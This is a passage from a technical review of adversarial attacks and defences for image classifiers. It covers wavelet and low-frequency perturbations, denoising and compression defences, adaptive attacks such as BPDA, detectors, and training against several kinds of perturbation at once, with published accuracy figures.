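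The L2 ball also leaves out much of the L∞ ball. A perturbation that changes every value in an ImageNet image by 4/255 has an L2 norm of 6.1, about twice the L2 ball's radius. By the dual-norm rule for first-order gains, the L2 attacker does better when the gradient's L1 norm is less than 188 times its L2 norm on ImageNet, or 27 times on CIFAR-100. Both thresholds are just under half the largest possible ratio. Gradients with Gaussian entries reach about 80% of that maximum, so they favour the L∞ attacker. But L∞ training lowers the ratio by concentrating the gradient in fewer values, so matching the balls by volume may favour the L2 attacker on L∞-trained models.

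For an ellipsoid, volume gives even less information, because it fixes only the product of the axis lengths. With 150,528 axes, one could be a thousand times as long as the radius of the ball, and the volume would stay the same if each of the others were 0.005% shorter than the radius. The attacker could then make a change a thousand times as large in that one direction.

*ANCER* (2021) certifies ellipsoids using a different noise level σᵢ for each input value. The largest L2 ball inside such an ellipsoid depends on the smallest σᵢ, while the volume depends on their geometric mean. For this reason, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) treats volume as an auxiliary measure, not a formal guarantee. The certified protection is weakest along the ellipsoid's shortest axis, although an attacker may gain most by changing the input along the longest one.

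The results suggest that the Gabor attack's budget hardly limits it. Doubling the budget changed the transfer rate on RobustBench models from 63.4% to 63.5% on ImageNet and from 85.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack's rate rose by 11 and 20 points when its limit doubled. If the ellipsoid had been limiting the Gabor attack, enlarging it should have raised the transfer rate.

The published settings support the same conclusion. Along each side of the image, the frame uses a smooth window as wide as the image and only two frequencies, zero and the highest possible. If the window's shifts wrap around the edges, as is usual for discrete Gabor frames, every pattern gets the same weight and M is close to zero for the middle frequencies. For a 32 by 32 channel, the longest axes would then be more than 70 times the radius of a ball of equal volume, which is more than the valid pixel range allows.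 But the attack's example images had a higher SSIM than AutoAttack's, which is hard to reconcile with changes that large. The software may build the frame or its budget differently, or the attack's 20 steps may end well short of the boundary. Kouni's group measured success rates and SSIM, but the L2 and L∞ norms of the perturbations would show which explanation is right.

Araujo's group originally justified volume matching by showing that the two balls hardly overlap in high dimensions. Their table lists the overlap for CIFAR as 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ of the volume, although the formula in their proof gives an upper bound of only about 10⁻¹³. The overlap is negligible either way, yet L∞ training gave a good deal of protection against L2 attacks, so overlap does not predict what an attack will find. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*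 (2019) compared an L1 ball with an L∞ ball that contained most of the L1 ball's volume, and none of the L1 adversarial examples that PGD found was inside the L∞ ball. Volume is a poor guide here because attacks look for unusual points near the edges of a set rather than typical ones.

### Is AutoAttack a fair baseline for transfer?

AutoAttack is a good baseline for measuring robust accuracy because it searches for any perturbation inside the ball that fools a given model. However, none of its four components optimizes the perturbation to transfer to other models, and once one component fools the source model on an image, the others do not need to run on that image. An adversarial example just past the source model's decision boundary can easily fail on a model with a slightly different boundary.

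Attacks built for transfer use extra techniques such as momentum. *TESSER*, which creates perturbations on vision transformers and favours smooth ones, reached 53.55% success on adversarially trained convolutional networks. This figure is not directly comparable with the 63.4% from Kouni's group, because the models and settings differ, but it suggests that AutoAttack's 30.9% may be a weak baseline for transfer.

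Two more baselines would make the comparison much more informative. L2 PGD in a ball of equal volume would show how much of the advantage comes from leaving the L∞ ball rather than from the Gabor frame. A momentum attack inside the L∞ ball would show how much an attack gains from being designed to transfer. The current results show that L∞-trained models are vulnerable to some structured perturbations crafted on other models, which is useful to anyone who relies on them. They do not show that these models fail within the L∞ budgets they were trained for, and they do not contradict any certificate.

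### Wavelet-AdvGAN

*Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Wavelet Transform* (2026) reports that an attack using an actual wavelet transform succeeded against two defences. The method, Wavelet-AdvGAN, trains a generator network to produce a perturbation for any CIFAR-10 image in a single pass that takes less than 0.01 seconds. Part of the training loss compares the original and attacked images in the LL, LH, HL and HH subbands, weighting LL twice as heavily as each of the others. A module inside the generator also uses wavelets to pick out local features.

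The first defence was ordinary data augmentation, such as flips, rotations and small colour changes. The second added adversarial training. Across five networks, the attack's success rate was on average 1.31 percentage points higher than that of earlier generator attacks under the first defence and 1.22 points higher under the second, or 1.26 overall. All the success rates were above 92%.

The attack's budget explains why the adversarial training helped so little. The generator could change each value by up to 0.3 (76.5/255), while the defender had trained with the fast gradient sign method at 0.1, with only 10% of the training samples adversarial. The perturbations can therefore be far outside the ball used in training, and even a model trained more thoroughly at 8/255 would have had no guarantee against them. Data augmentation is not normally a defence against adversarial attacks.

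The gain over other generators is more relevant to the value of wavelets, since AdvGAN, which Wavelet-AdvGAN extends, had the same limit of 0.3. Removing the subband loss reduced the success rate by an average of 0.74 points, and removing the local-feature module reduced it by 3.68, so the wavelet components seem to help the generator a little. The attack changed fewer pixels than the others, but its L2 norm was slightly larger, by 0.013 to 0.048. GE-AdvGAN, another generator attack, had a success rate 11 points lower, but its limit was apparently 16/255, less than a quarter of Wavelet-AdvGAN's.

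## Do denoising and compression remove wavelet perturbations?

Denoising and compression remove perturbations made of small changes to many wavelet coefficients, but they leave larger changes to a few coefficients and most changes to the coarse image. Attackers can exploit this without wavelets, since pixel attacks that take the defence into account also defeat simple filters and JPEG. Some learned purifiers resist such attacks better, but their developers have tested them mainly against pixel attacks.

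### What a threshold removes

*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018) describes the noise model behind wavelet denoising, in which each measured value is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. After an orthonormal transform, every coefficient has noise of the same σ, but the picture has a few large coefficients and many near zero. Large coefficients therefore probably belong to the picture, and small ones are probably noise.

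The denoiser picks a threshold T and applies one of two rules to each coefficient c:

- Hard thresholding keeps c if |c| > T and otherwise sets it to zero.
- Soft thresholding replaces c with sign(c) × max(0, |c| − T).

A standard choice is T = σ√(2 ln n) for n values, which is roughly the largest value that pure noise would reach.

Using soft thresholding as a defence assumes that adversarial noise is also spread thinly across the coefficients. Suppose every pixel value moves by 8/255 with a random sign, and the threshold T is 0.05. The root-mean-square change to a coefficient is 0.031. In a flat area, only one level 1 Haar coefficient in eight exceeds the threshold, and soft thresholding reduces each of those from 0.063 to 0.013 in magnitude. This removes about 98% of the noise's squared L2 norm at that level. The next table compares this typical noise with larger changes to single coefficients.

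| Change | Clean value, before and after denoising | Attacked value, before and after denoising | Change that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense noise in a flat area | 0 → 0 | 0.031 → 0 | 0 |
| Dense noise on an edge | 0.3 → 0.25 | 0.331 → 0.281 | 0.031 |
| One large change in a flat area | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One large change on an edge | 0.3 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 0.2 |

A change that raises a coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5 survives in full, because the denoiser subtracts 0.05 from both values. The dense noise also survives where the coefficient was already large. A higher threshold barely helps. For one 32 by 32 channel and σ = 8/255, the standard formula gives T = 0.117, but the difference of 0.2 still gets through. Removing it completely would take a threshold of at least 0.5, which would also delete every level 1 edge weaker than half the maximum contrast.

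The attacker can do this without exceeding the pixel budget. Changing a wavelet coefficient by 0.2 moves four pixels by 25.5/255 at level 1, but 256 pixels by 3.2/255 at level 4. Denoising software also usually leaves the coarse subband unchanged, so it doesn't remove perturbations there.

With a fixed threshold and an orthonormal wavelet, soft thresholding never increases the L2 distance between two images, so an L2 certificate for the denoised image also covers the original image at the same radius. Hard thresholding can magnify a small change near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, moving a coefficient from 0.049 to 0.051 changes the output from 0 to 0.051.

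An attacker who knows the threshold can also compute gradients through the denoiser. Soft thresholding has a slope of 1 for coefficients above the threshold and 0 for those below it, so the gradient with respect to the input image is

Wᵀ M W g

where g is the gradient at the denoised image and M keeps only the coefficients that survived. Shaham and colleagues derived almost the same formula for what they call a filtered gradient attack, which changes only the patterns a defence retains. The gradient is zero for every coefficient below the threshold, so this attack cannot tell that raising one of them far enough would help.

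In a comparison of several defences on 1,000 images from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, JPEG compression generally worked best against attackers who did not know about the defence, and soft thresholding second best. Soft thresholding lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 91.1%, while JPEG compression lowered it to 88.3%.

### Pixel Deflection and the Guided Denoiser

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) introduced Pixel Deflection, the best-known defence that uses wavelet thresholding. The defence replaces about 100 random pixels, mostly outside the area where the classifier detects an object, with random neighbours. It then smooths the image by soft-thresholding its Haar wavelet coefficients.

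The BayesShrink rule sets the threshold in each subband to T = σ²/σₓ, where σₓ is the spread of the clean image's coefficients. With σ = 0.04, a subband with σₓ = 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.016, while one with σₓ = 0.02 gets 0.08. The program estimates σₓ from the image it receives, so a few large adversarial changes can raise the estimate and lower the threshold.

Prakash and colleagues argued that attacks ignore the frequency content of an image and so leave traces that wavelets can find. This is a reasonable description of the attacks they tested, but not of an attack that chooses its own wavelet coefficients. They also measured each half of the defence separately on images that the classifier normally gets right:

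| Attack | No defence | Wavelet denoising only | Pixel deflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.0% | 40.6% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Iterated gradient sign method | 14.1% | 31.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 61.1% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

Wavelet denoising alone did little against the two sign attacks, although their noise is dense. It worked well against Carlini–Wagner, probably because that attack stops just past the decision boundary, where any small disturbance can restore the correct label. Combining hard thresholding with pixel deflection reduced accuracy on clean images to 39.5%, though a poorly chosen threshold could explain this.

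None of these attacks took the defence into account. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD on the defended classifier with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Pixel replacement has no useful gradient, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence when computing the output but treats the replacement as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The attack also produced a chosen wrong class 97% of the time, counting an image as a success only if the randomised defence gave that class in nine runs out of ten.

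They also attacked the Guided Denoiser, a neural network that cleans the image before classification. It is differentiable and has no randomness, so ordinary PGD through both networks was enough to defeat it. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong class every time.

Athalye and Carlini argue that robustness against attackers who are unaware of a defence has little practical value, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. Their results also show that attackers did not need to go outside the pixel budget to defeat either defence. Ordinary pixel perturbations were enough, even under a stricter limit than the defences' developers had considered.

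Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, denoise an image by thresholding its wavelet coefficients, then use a neural network to enlarge it and fill in new detail. They describe adversarial perturbations as generally high-frequency and report a strong defence when the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. A non-differentiable thresholding step had not protected Pixel Deflection, but they expected theirs to make the defence harder to attack.

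### Compression and learned purifiers

JPEG 2000 rounds wavelet coefficients towards zero, which has much the same effect as hard thresholding. With a step size of 0.1, every coefficient smaller than 0.1 in magnitude becomes zero, but 0.3 and 0.5 remain distinct. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG 2000 protected a classifier better than JPEG, especially at high compression, mainly because it removes high-frequency content. The paper reports success against the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, both of which produce dense pixel noise.

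JPEG is a much weaker defence when the attacker accounts for it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (*Keep It Real*, 2025) attacked a ResNet-50 behind several compressors on ImageNet, using a smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding to get gradients. They also tested learned compressors, some of which can produce reconstructions of varying realism. A realistic compressor replaces the detail it discarded with plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree. The table shows the accuracy under the strongest attack on each compressor.

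| Compressor | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ELIC | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

Realism clearly helped in both of the compressors that allow it to be varied. To check whether the realistic versions only seemed more robust because their gradients were hard for an attack to use, Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate each compressor and used that network's gradients instead. The realistic versions kept their advantage. But the attacks normally ran for only ten steps, and MRIC was tested only against PGD, so longer or more varied attacks could lower these figures. All the attacks used an L∞ budget in pixels. An attack on coarse wavelet coefficients would be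 a useful further test, because a compressor can invent fine detail, such as the leaves of a tree, but has to preserve the tree's overall shape and colour.

Diffusion purifiers add noise to the image and then use a generative model to remove it. They are harder to attack with BPDA than filters and JPEG are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that filters and JPEG leave an image almost unchanged, so an attacker can compute a good gradient by treating them as if they did nothing. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, which makes this approximation poor. A failed BPDA attack on such a purifier is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The same paper finds that purification seldom restores a classifier's original response and more often suppresses or redirects the effect of the perturbation.

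*TARO* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for a stronger attack that averages the gradient over many random runs of the defence. Two earlier purifiers kept 37.3% and 51.3% accuracy, compared with 65% to 66% for three adversarially trained models. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% for its purifier across L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but its 20-step white-box attack used only L∞ perturbations.

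Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* that adversarial damage tends to grow with frequency. To preserve the picture's content, their purifier copies the strength of the low frequencies from the attacked image into the cleaned one. Relying on the low frequencies in this way is sensible for ordinary noise, but a coarse wavelet attack could exploit it, because the purifier also copies any change the attacker makes to those strengths.

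### WGAP rewrites the details

WGAP, a generator attack from Santamaria-Pang and colleagues, produced the most striking results against these defences. It decomposes an image with the Daubechies db2 wavelet, passes the detail coefficients of one chosen level through a generator network, and rebuilds the image from the new details and the original coarse coefficients. They trained the generator to make an undefended Inception-v3 predict the class to which it had originally assigned the lowest probability, then tested the perturbations on 1,000 ImageNet images.

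The table shows the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label the attack changed. GAP is a similar generator that works on pixels. The randomization defence randomly resizes and pads each image before classification.

| Budget and attack | Undefended Inception-v3 | JPEG | Randomization | Guided Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, GAP | 84.4% | 10.7% | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| 0.05, WGAP level 1 | 91.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 57.8% |
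| 0.05, WGAP level 2 | 81.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% | 33.9% |
| 0.05, WGAP level 3 | 34.2% | 30.7% | 30.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.1, GAP | 92.6% | 15.1% | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| 0.1, WGAP level 1 | 97.6% | 96.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| 0.1, WGAP level 2 | 85.4% | 77.9% | 76.0% | 61.1% |
| 0.1, WGAP level 3 | 55.4% | 51.1% | 47.0% | 22.8% |
| 0.25, GAP | 95.1% | 23.3% | 25.1% | 29.8% |
| 0.25, WGAP level 1 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
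| 0.25, WGAP level 2 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 68.9% |
| 0.25, WGAP level 3 | 56.3% | 53.0% | 44.5% | 30.7% |

Although WGAP was not adapted to any of the defences, at level 1 it succeeded against them several times as often as GAP did. Its perturbations were strongest at edges, where image coefficients are large and both rounding and thresholding preserve changes. This may be why fine-detail changes survived JPEG compression, even though it removes much of an image's fine detail.

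Level 1 probably did best partly because it gave the generator more coefficients to change. Its details make up three quarters of all coefficients, compared with about 19% for level 2 and 5% for level 3. The order reversed against Comdefend, a learned compression defence. At a budget of 0.05, the fooling rate was 77.5% for level 2 and 65.3% for level 1, and doubling the budget lowered both rates.

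The budget is a soft limit. When a perturbation exceeds it, the training loss includes a penalty proportional to 1 − SSIM, but the generator can still learn to produce such perturbations if they are effective enough to outweigh the penalty. The attack never projects the result back inside the budget. At level 1, the average L2 norm was 4.2% with a budget of 0.05 and 5.1% with a budget of 0.1. Both averages were within budget, but individual images may have exceeded it.

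Santamaria-Pang and colleagues do not define these percentages. If they are relative to the image's own L2 norm, 4.2% corresponds to a norm of about 8 for a 224 by 224 image with typical values near 0.5, well above the usual ImageNet budget of 3. The original GAP had a norm of 3.3%, so part of WGAP's advantage could come from larger perturbations. The norms for the budgeted versions of GAP in the table would show whether it does, but the paper does not give them.

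P-RGF, a pixel attack that combines another model's gradients with queries to the defended model, also did well. It fooled JPEG 81.1% of the time, randomization 82.3% and the Guided Denoiser 89.5%. Pixel attacks can therefore get past these defences too, and WGAP's advantage is that it needs no queries.

The paper's Theorem 1 is meant to show that a limit on the pixel change also limits the change to the detail coefficients. Its proof bounds a sum of changes by the largest one, which is wrong in general. For example, if two coefficients change by 0.3 and 0.4, the perturbation's L2 norm is 0.5, which is more than 0.4. The needed result follows directly from the fact that the wavelet transform preserves L2 length. If the perturbation's pixel norm is at most ε, the norm of the coefficient changes at any level is also at most ε. The theorem does not imply that an attack on one level is as strong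 as an attack on all of them, since fixing the other coefficients leaves fewer possible perturbations.

### Searching at low frequencies

WGAP keeps the coarse image and changes the details, but an attacker can also keep the details and change the coarse image. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) adapts the boundary attack, a black-box method that uses only the predicted label. The original attack starts from an image the classifier already mislabels and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The adapted version draws these steps from low DCT frequencies.

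The pixel and low-frequency versions of the attack were tested on a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression at quality 75 and, separately, behind a filter that reduces each colour value to 3 bits. The pixel version made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version reduced the mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without information about which defence was in place. Rounding probably absorbs small random pixel steps, so the attacker learns nothing from the model's outputs. A low-frequency step of the same length puts its change into fewer coefficients and is more likely to survive rounding.

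The perturbations were large, since a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an L2 norm of 12.3, about four times the usual budget. White-box results from the same paper suggest that low-frequency perturbations can be much smaller when the attacker has gradients. Against an undefended model, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image using 2,352 DCT coefficients, the same number as the coarse coefficients at level 3 of a Haar transform. Its mean squared error corresponds to an L2 norm of about 3.2, compared with 2.0 when the attack could use all 150,528 coefficients.

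*WaveTransform* compares a wavelet attack and a pixel attack against the same defence, kernel smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by about 30 percentage points but did not help against WaveTransform. Even when WaveTransform targeted only the HH subband, smoothing lowered accuracy from 13.8% to 10.1%. This is surprising because smoothing is meant to suppress fine patterns, although clipping moves some of the change into other subbands. When WaveTransform can use all subbands, it can reach the same perturbations as PGD at this limit, so the difference comes from which perturbations each search finds. An adaptive pixel attack might also have found perturbations that survive smoothing.

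### Newer denoisers and detectors

*Trans-defense* replaces the fixed threshold with a trained network. At each of three scales, the network combines features of the image and its detail subbands, and it reconstructs a clean image. A second stage retrains the classifier on the denoised images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with both stages had 83.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 74.8% without retraining and 64.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The perturbation limit in the test was apparently 0.05, or about 13/255.

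These figures are probably far too optimistic. The tests used the fast gradient sign method, PGD and two other iterated sign attacks, all applied to pixels. *Trans-defense* reports no adaptive or wavelet attacks. Its network is differentiable, so an attacker could run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, as Athalye and Carlini did with the Guided Denoiser. Changing a few large wavelet coefficients would test the defence's assumption that most of the perturbation lies in the detail coefficients.

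A detector tries to recognise an attack instead of removing it. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones and ask whether both could come from the same distribution. The test uses the classifier's internal features and combines two measurements. One is how widely the features of a batch are spread:

V = 1 − average similarity between two different images in the batch

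The detector squares the difference between V for the clean set and V for the incoming batch. The other measurement adds Gaussian noise to each image and compares how the features vary in response. The program sets the alarm threshold by repeatedly pooling the two sets and splitting them at random, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

On CIFAR-10, USAD detected every batch of ten PGD images at 4/255. Zhou and colleagues then used an adaptive attack designed to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's measurements close to normal. The detection rate fell to 81.8% for batches of ten but was still 99.8% for batches of 20. With the feature-spread measurement alone, detection fell from 100% to 18.6% for batches of ten, so combining the measurements matters.

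The main experiments include no wavelet attack. USAD does not assume that adversarial noise is fine or thinly spread, so there is no obvious reason a wavelet perturbation would evade it, but an attacker could include USAD's measurements in a wavelet attack's objective. An easier way to evade USAD is to mix attacked images with clean ones. When only ten images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, USAD flagged the batch 35% of the time. It also cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming images can trigger a false alarm.

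## Can a defence cover several kinds of perturbation at once?

A defender can train one model against several kinds of perturbation, but the model is usually somewhat less robust to each kind than a model trained on that kind alone. Training on L∞, L2 and L1 budgets together covers many more wavelet changes than training on L∞ alone, but it doesn't cover large changes to coarse coefficients, such as colour shifts. Models that learn to resist those large changes have tended to lose robustness to pixel noise.

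### Training on a union of sets

If an attacker can choose a perturbation from any of several sets, the full perturbation set is their union. Union accuracy measures robustness to such an attacker as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two ways to train for it. Both run a separate attack for each set on every training image. The "max" strategy trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them and averages the losses. A variant that needs less computation picks one kind of attack at random for each batch.

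Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that each of these attacks searches only its own ball and ignores the perturbations that the others allow. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) is a single attack that computes the gradient once per step and makes one candidate for each norm: a sign step for L∞, a step parallel to the gradient for L2, and a step on the largest gradient entries for L1. It projects each candidate onto that norm's ball, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies.

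| Training | No attack | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L∞ training, MSD lost less than three points of L∞ robustness but gained 37 points against L1 attacks. The L1-only model resisted the gradient attack it had trained on but not attacks that use only the model's decisions, which means its gradients had become misleading. The max and avg models had the same problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Max did better than avg on MNIST, whereas avg had done better on CIFAR-10. MSD again came first, with 58.4% union accuracy.

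None of these models trained on wavelet coefficients, but the three balls together contain many wavelet changes. With an L∞ limit of 0.03 alone, an attacker can change a single level 1 Haar coefficient by at most 0.06. The L1 ball of radius 12 allows any valid change to that coefficient, and the union allows a single-coefficient change of at least 0.75 at every level from 1 to 5. Changes to many coefficients at once can fall outside all three balls, as in the earlier example, where 100 level 1 coefficients each move by 0.4 and the L1 norm is 80.

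### Why robustness may not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one set of perturbations can rule out robustness to another. In their example, each input has one strong value, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak values, which are only slightly correlated with it. If there are 10,000 weak values with an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time.

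An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can shift every weak value to the other class's average, but can barely move the strong value. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong value, but can move the average of the weak ones by at most 0.0002. A classifier that relies on the strong value therefore resists the L∞ attacker and fails against the L1 attacker, and one that relies on the weak values does the opposite. By the theorem, no classifier can have an average error against these two attackers below 50%, the error rate of guessing.

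The proof doesn't depend on the values being pixels. If an image's wavelet coefficients followed this distribution, robustness to many small coefficient changes would conflict in the same way with robustness to one large change. The conflict is milder on real images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that max training usually added five to ten percentage points of error compared with models trained on each attack separately.

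They also considered an attacker who mixes perturbations, for example half an L∞ perturbation plus half an L1 perturbation. For a linear classifier, the gain from a mixture is the weighted average of the two separate gains, so it never exceeds the larger one. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved much the same. This reasoning also applies to mixing a pixel ball with a wavelet ball, as long as the loss is roughly linear over both. It fails for rotations, which do not simply add a bounded vector to the image, and combining rotations with L∞ noise produced a stronger attack.

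### TaFD and the conflict with colour shifts

Xie and colleagues study a conflict between pixel noise and colour attacks, which shift an image's colours across the whole picture. Suppose that, to do its task, a classifier must respond to changes in some direction u, so that its loss gradient g satisfies gᵀu ≥ C. The shortest gradient that does this has an L2 norm of C/‖u‖. To ignore small colour changes as well, g must be perpendicular to the subspace V that contains them. The shortest possible gradient then has a norm of

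C / (distance from u to V)

If u is (0.6, 0.8) and V is the horizontal axis, the gradient's norm rises from C to 1.25C. An L2 attack raises the loss in proportion to this norm, so the model becomes 25% more sensitive to small L2 noise. Training against L2 noise turns the gradient back towards u, which makes the model sensitive to colour again.

The argument shows why a conflict can arise but not how large it will be, because it requires complete invariance to V and assumes that the required direction u stays fixed. V could also be a wavelet subband, but an ordinary L2 ball already contains perturbations in every subband, so the conflict would arise only if the defender wanted extra robustness in one of them.

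The TaFD defence uses different parts of the network for different attacks. It groups attacks whose images have similar distributions of energy across Fourier frequencies and colour channels. A small classifier learns to predict an image's group. At several points in the main network, learned masks split the features by frequency, and only the predicted group's convolution processes its share. A parallel convolution processes the unsplit features for every image. The main experiment had six groups for seven attacks, so nearly every attack had its own convolution.

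Xie and colleagues compare TaFD with two other methods that train on several attacks. RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adjusts gradients and class scores to balance robustness across Lp norms. MNG, by Madaan, Shin and Hwang, learns to generate useful noise. According to *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023), it uses meta-learning to make the model respond consistently to different perturbations. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracies for a ResNet-34. ACE is one of the five colour attacks, and the last two columns are averages.

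| Defence | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | ACE | Five colour attacks | All seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg training | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 35.2% | 31.9% |

TaFD has the best balance across the attacks, but its L∞ accuracy is little more than half of RAMP's. Five of the seven attacks change colours, which favours defences that do well on colour, though TaFD still leads if the two families are weighted equally. Xie and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but it cannot exceed a model's accuracy under its worst single attack, so it is at most 13.6% for TaFD, 4.7% for MNG and 1.8% for RAMP.

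Other results in the same paper suggest that the conflict depends partly on training. On a MobileViT, a small hybrid of convolutions and a transformer, TaFD had the highest CIFAR-100 accuracy under both the L∞ attack (22.4%) and ACE (21.6%). On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-34, MNG's L∞ accuracy was 1.7% after training with the five colour attacks but 39.9% after training with a different mix that included ACE. A fundamental conflict between colour and L∞ robustness would not explain such a large difference.

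Frequency masks also account for less than half of TaFD's gain over a version with one shared path. That version averaged 26.0% over the seven attacks. Separate convolutions without the masks raised the average to 29.4%, and adding the masks raised it by another 2.5 points.

In an adaptive test, the attacker tried to fool the group classifier and the main network at the same time. Under L∞ attacks, the group classifier's accuracy fell to nearly zero, but the main network was no less accurate than under the ordinary attack. This shows that the combined objective made a poor attack, so the test doesn't establish that the routing is safe. An attacker could instead target each convolution in turn and keep the best result. Black-box attacks would also help check whether the hard switch between convolutions hides useful gradients.

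Colour shifts are a low-frequency threat, but ACE and the other colour attacks do not search wavelet coefficients. A colour shift can still be extremely sparse in wavelets. Brightening one 32 by 32 channel evenly by 0.1 changes only one coarse coefficient in a five-level Haar transform, by 3.2, yet the L∞ norm of the change is three times the usual limit and its L2 norm is more than six times the usual limit. RAMP was trained on the colour attacks too, and still kept only 2.9% accuracy under ACE. Training on large coarse changes therefore does not guarantee robustness to them, at least for a method designed to balance Lp norms. This result provides little evidence about sparse changes to fine coefficients. TaFD was also trained on every attack in the test, so its results do not show how it would route an unfamiliar wavelet attack, which could spread its energy to resemble any of the groups.

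### Masking large patterns and training on small ones

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), from *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, handles strong and weak perturbations separately. Wavelet-based masking is meant to remove strong patterns, and a detector adversarially trained at 8/255 in L∞ handles weak ones. ASD targets printed patches and clothing textures that hide people from object detectors.

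The program converts the image to grey and applies a three-level Haar transform. At each position it computes the length of the vector (LH, HL, HH) and averages this over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. It marks positions where the average exceeds 0.17 at level 1, 0.34 at level 2 or 0.68 at level 3, then blurs the marked areas. It runs the detector on four versions of the image, one unmasked and three that use one, two or three levels, and merges the detections, so a patch has to hide the person in all four versions.

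The next table gives average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how often its detections are correct. The attacker knows the defence in every row except the first.

| Attack on Faster R-CNN | L∞ training only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| AdvPatch | 55.5% | 58.8% | 88.0% |
| AdvTshirt | 9.6% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| AdvTexture | 29.1% | 15.9% | 70.1% |
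| AdvCaT (camouflage clothing) | 39.6% | 4.7% | 54.6% |

The combination beat either part alone on all four attacks, by a wide margin on AdvPatch and the two textures. The combined system and the trained detector alone both stayed above 93% on two further attacks that use small pixel changes. The combined system is slower, taking 56.8 milliseconds per image instead of 22.5.

The paper tests three adaptive versions of AdvPatch. One follows gradients through the whole defence, another adds a penalty on the patch's wavelet details, and the third keeps every patch pixel between 0.415 and 0.585 so that the details cannot exceed the threshold. Against masking alone, the restricted range did the most damage, reducing average precision to 58.8%. Against both parts of the defence, the penalty did the most damage, reducing it to 88.0%.

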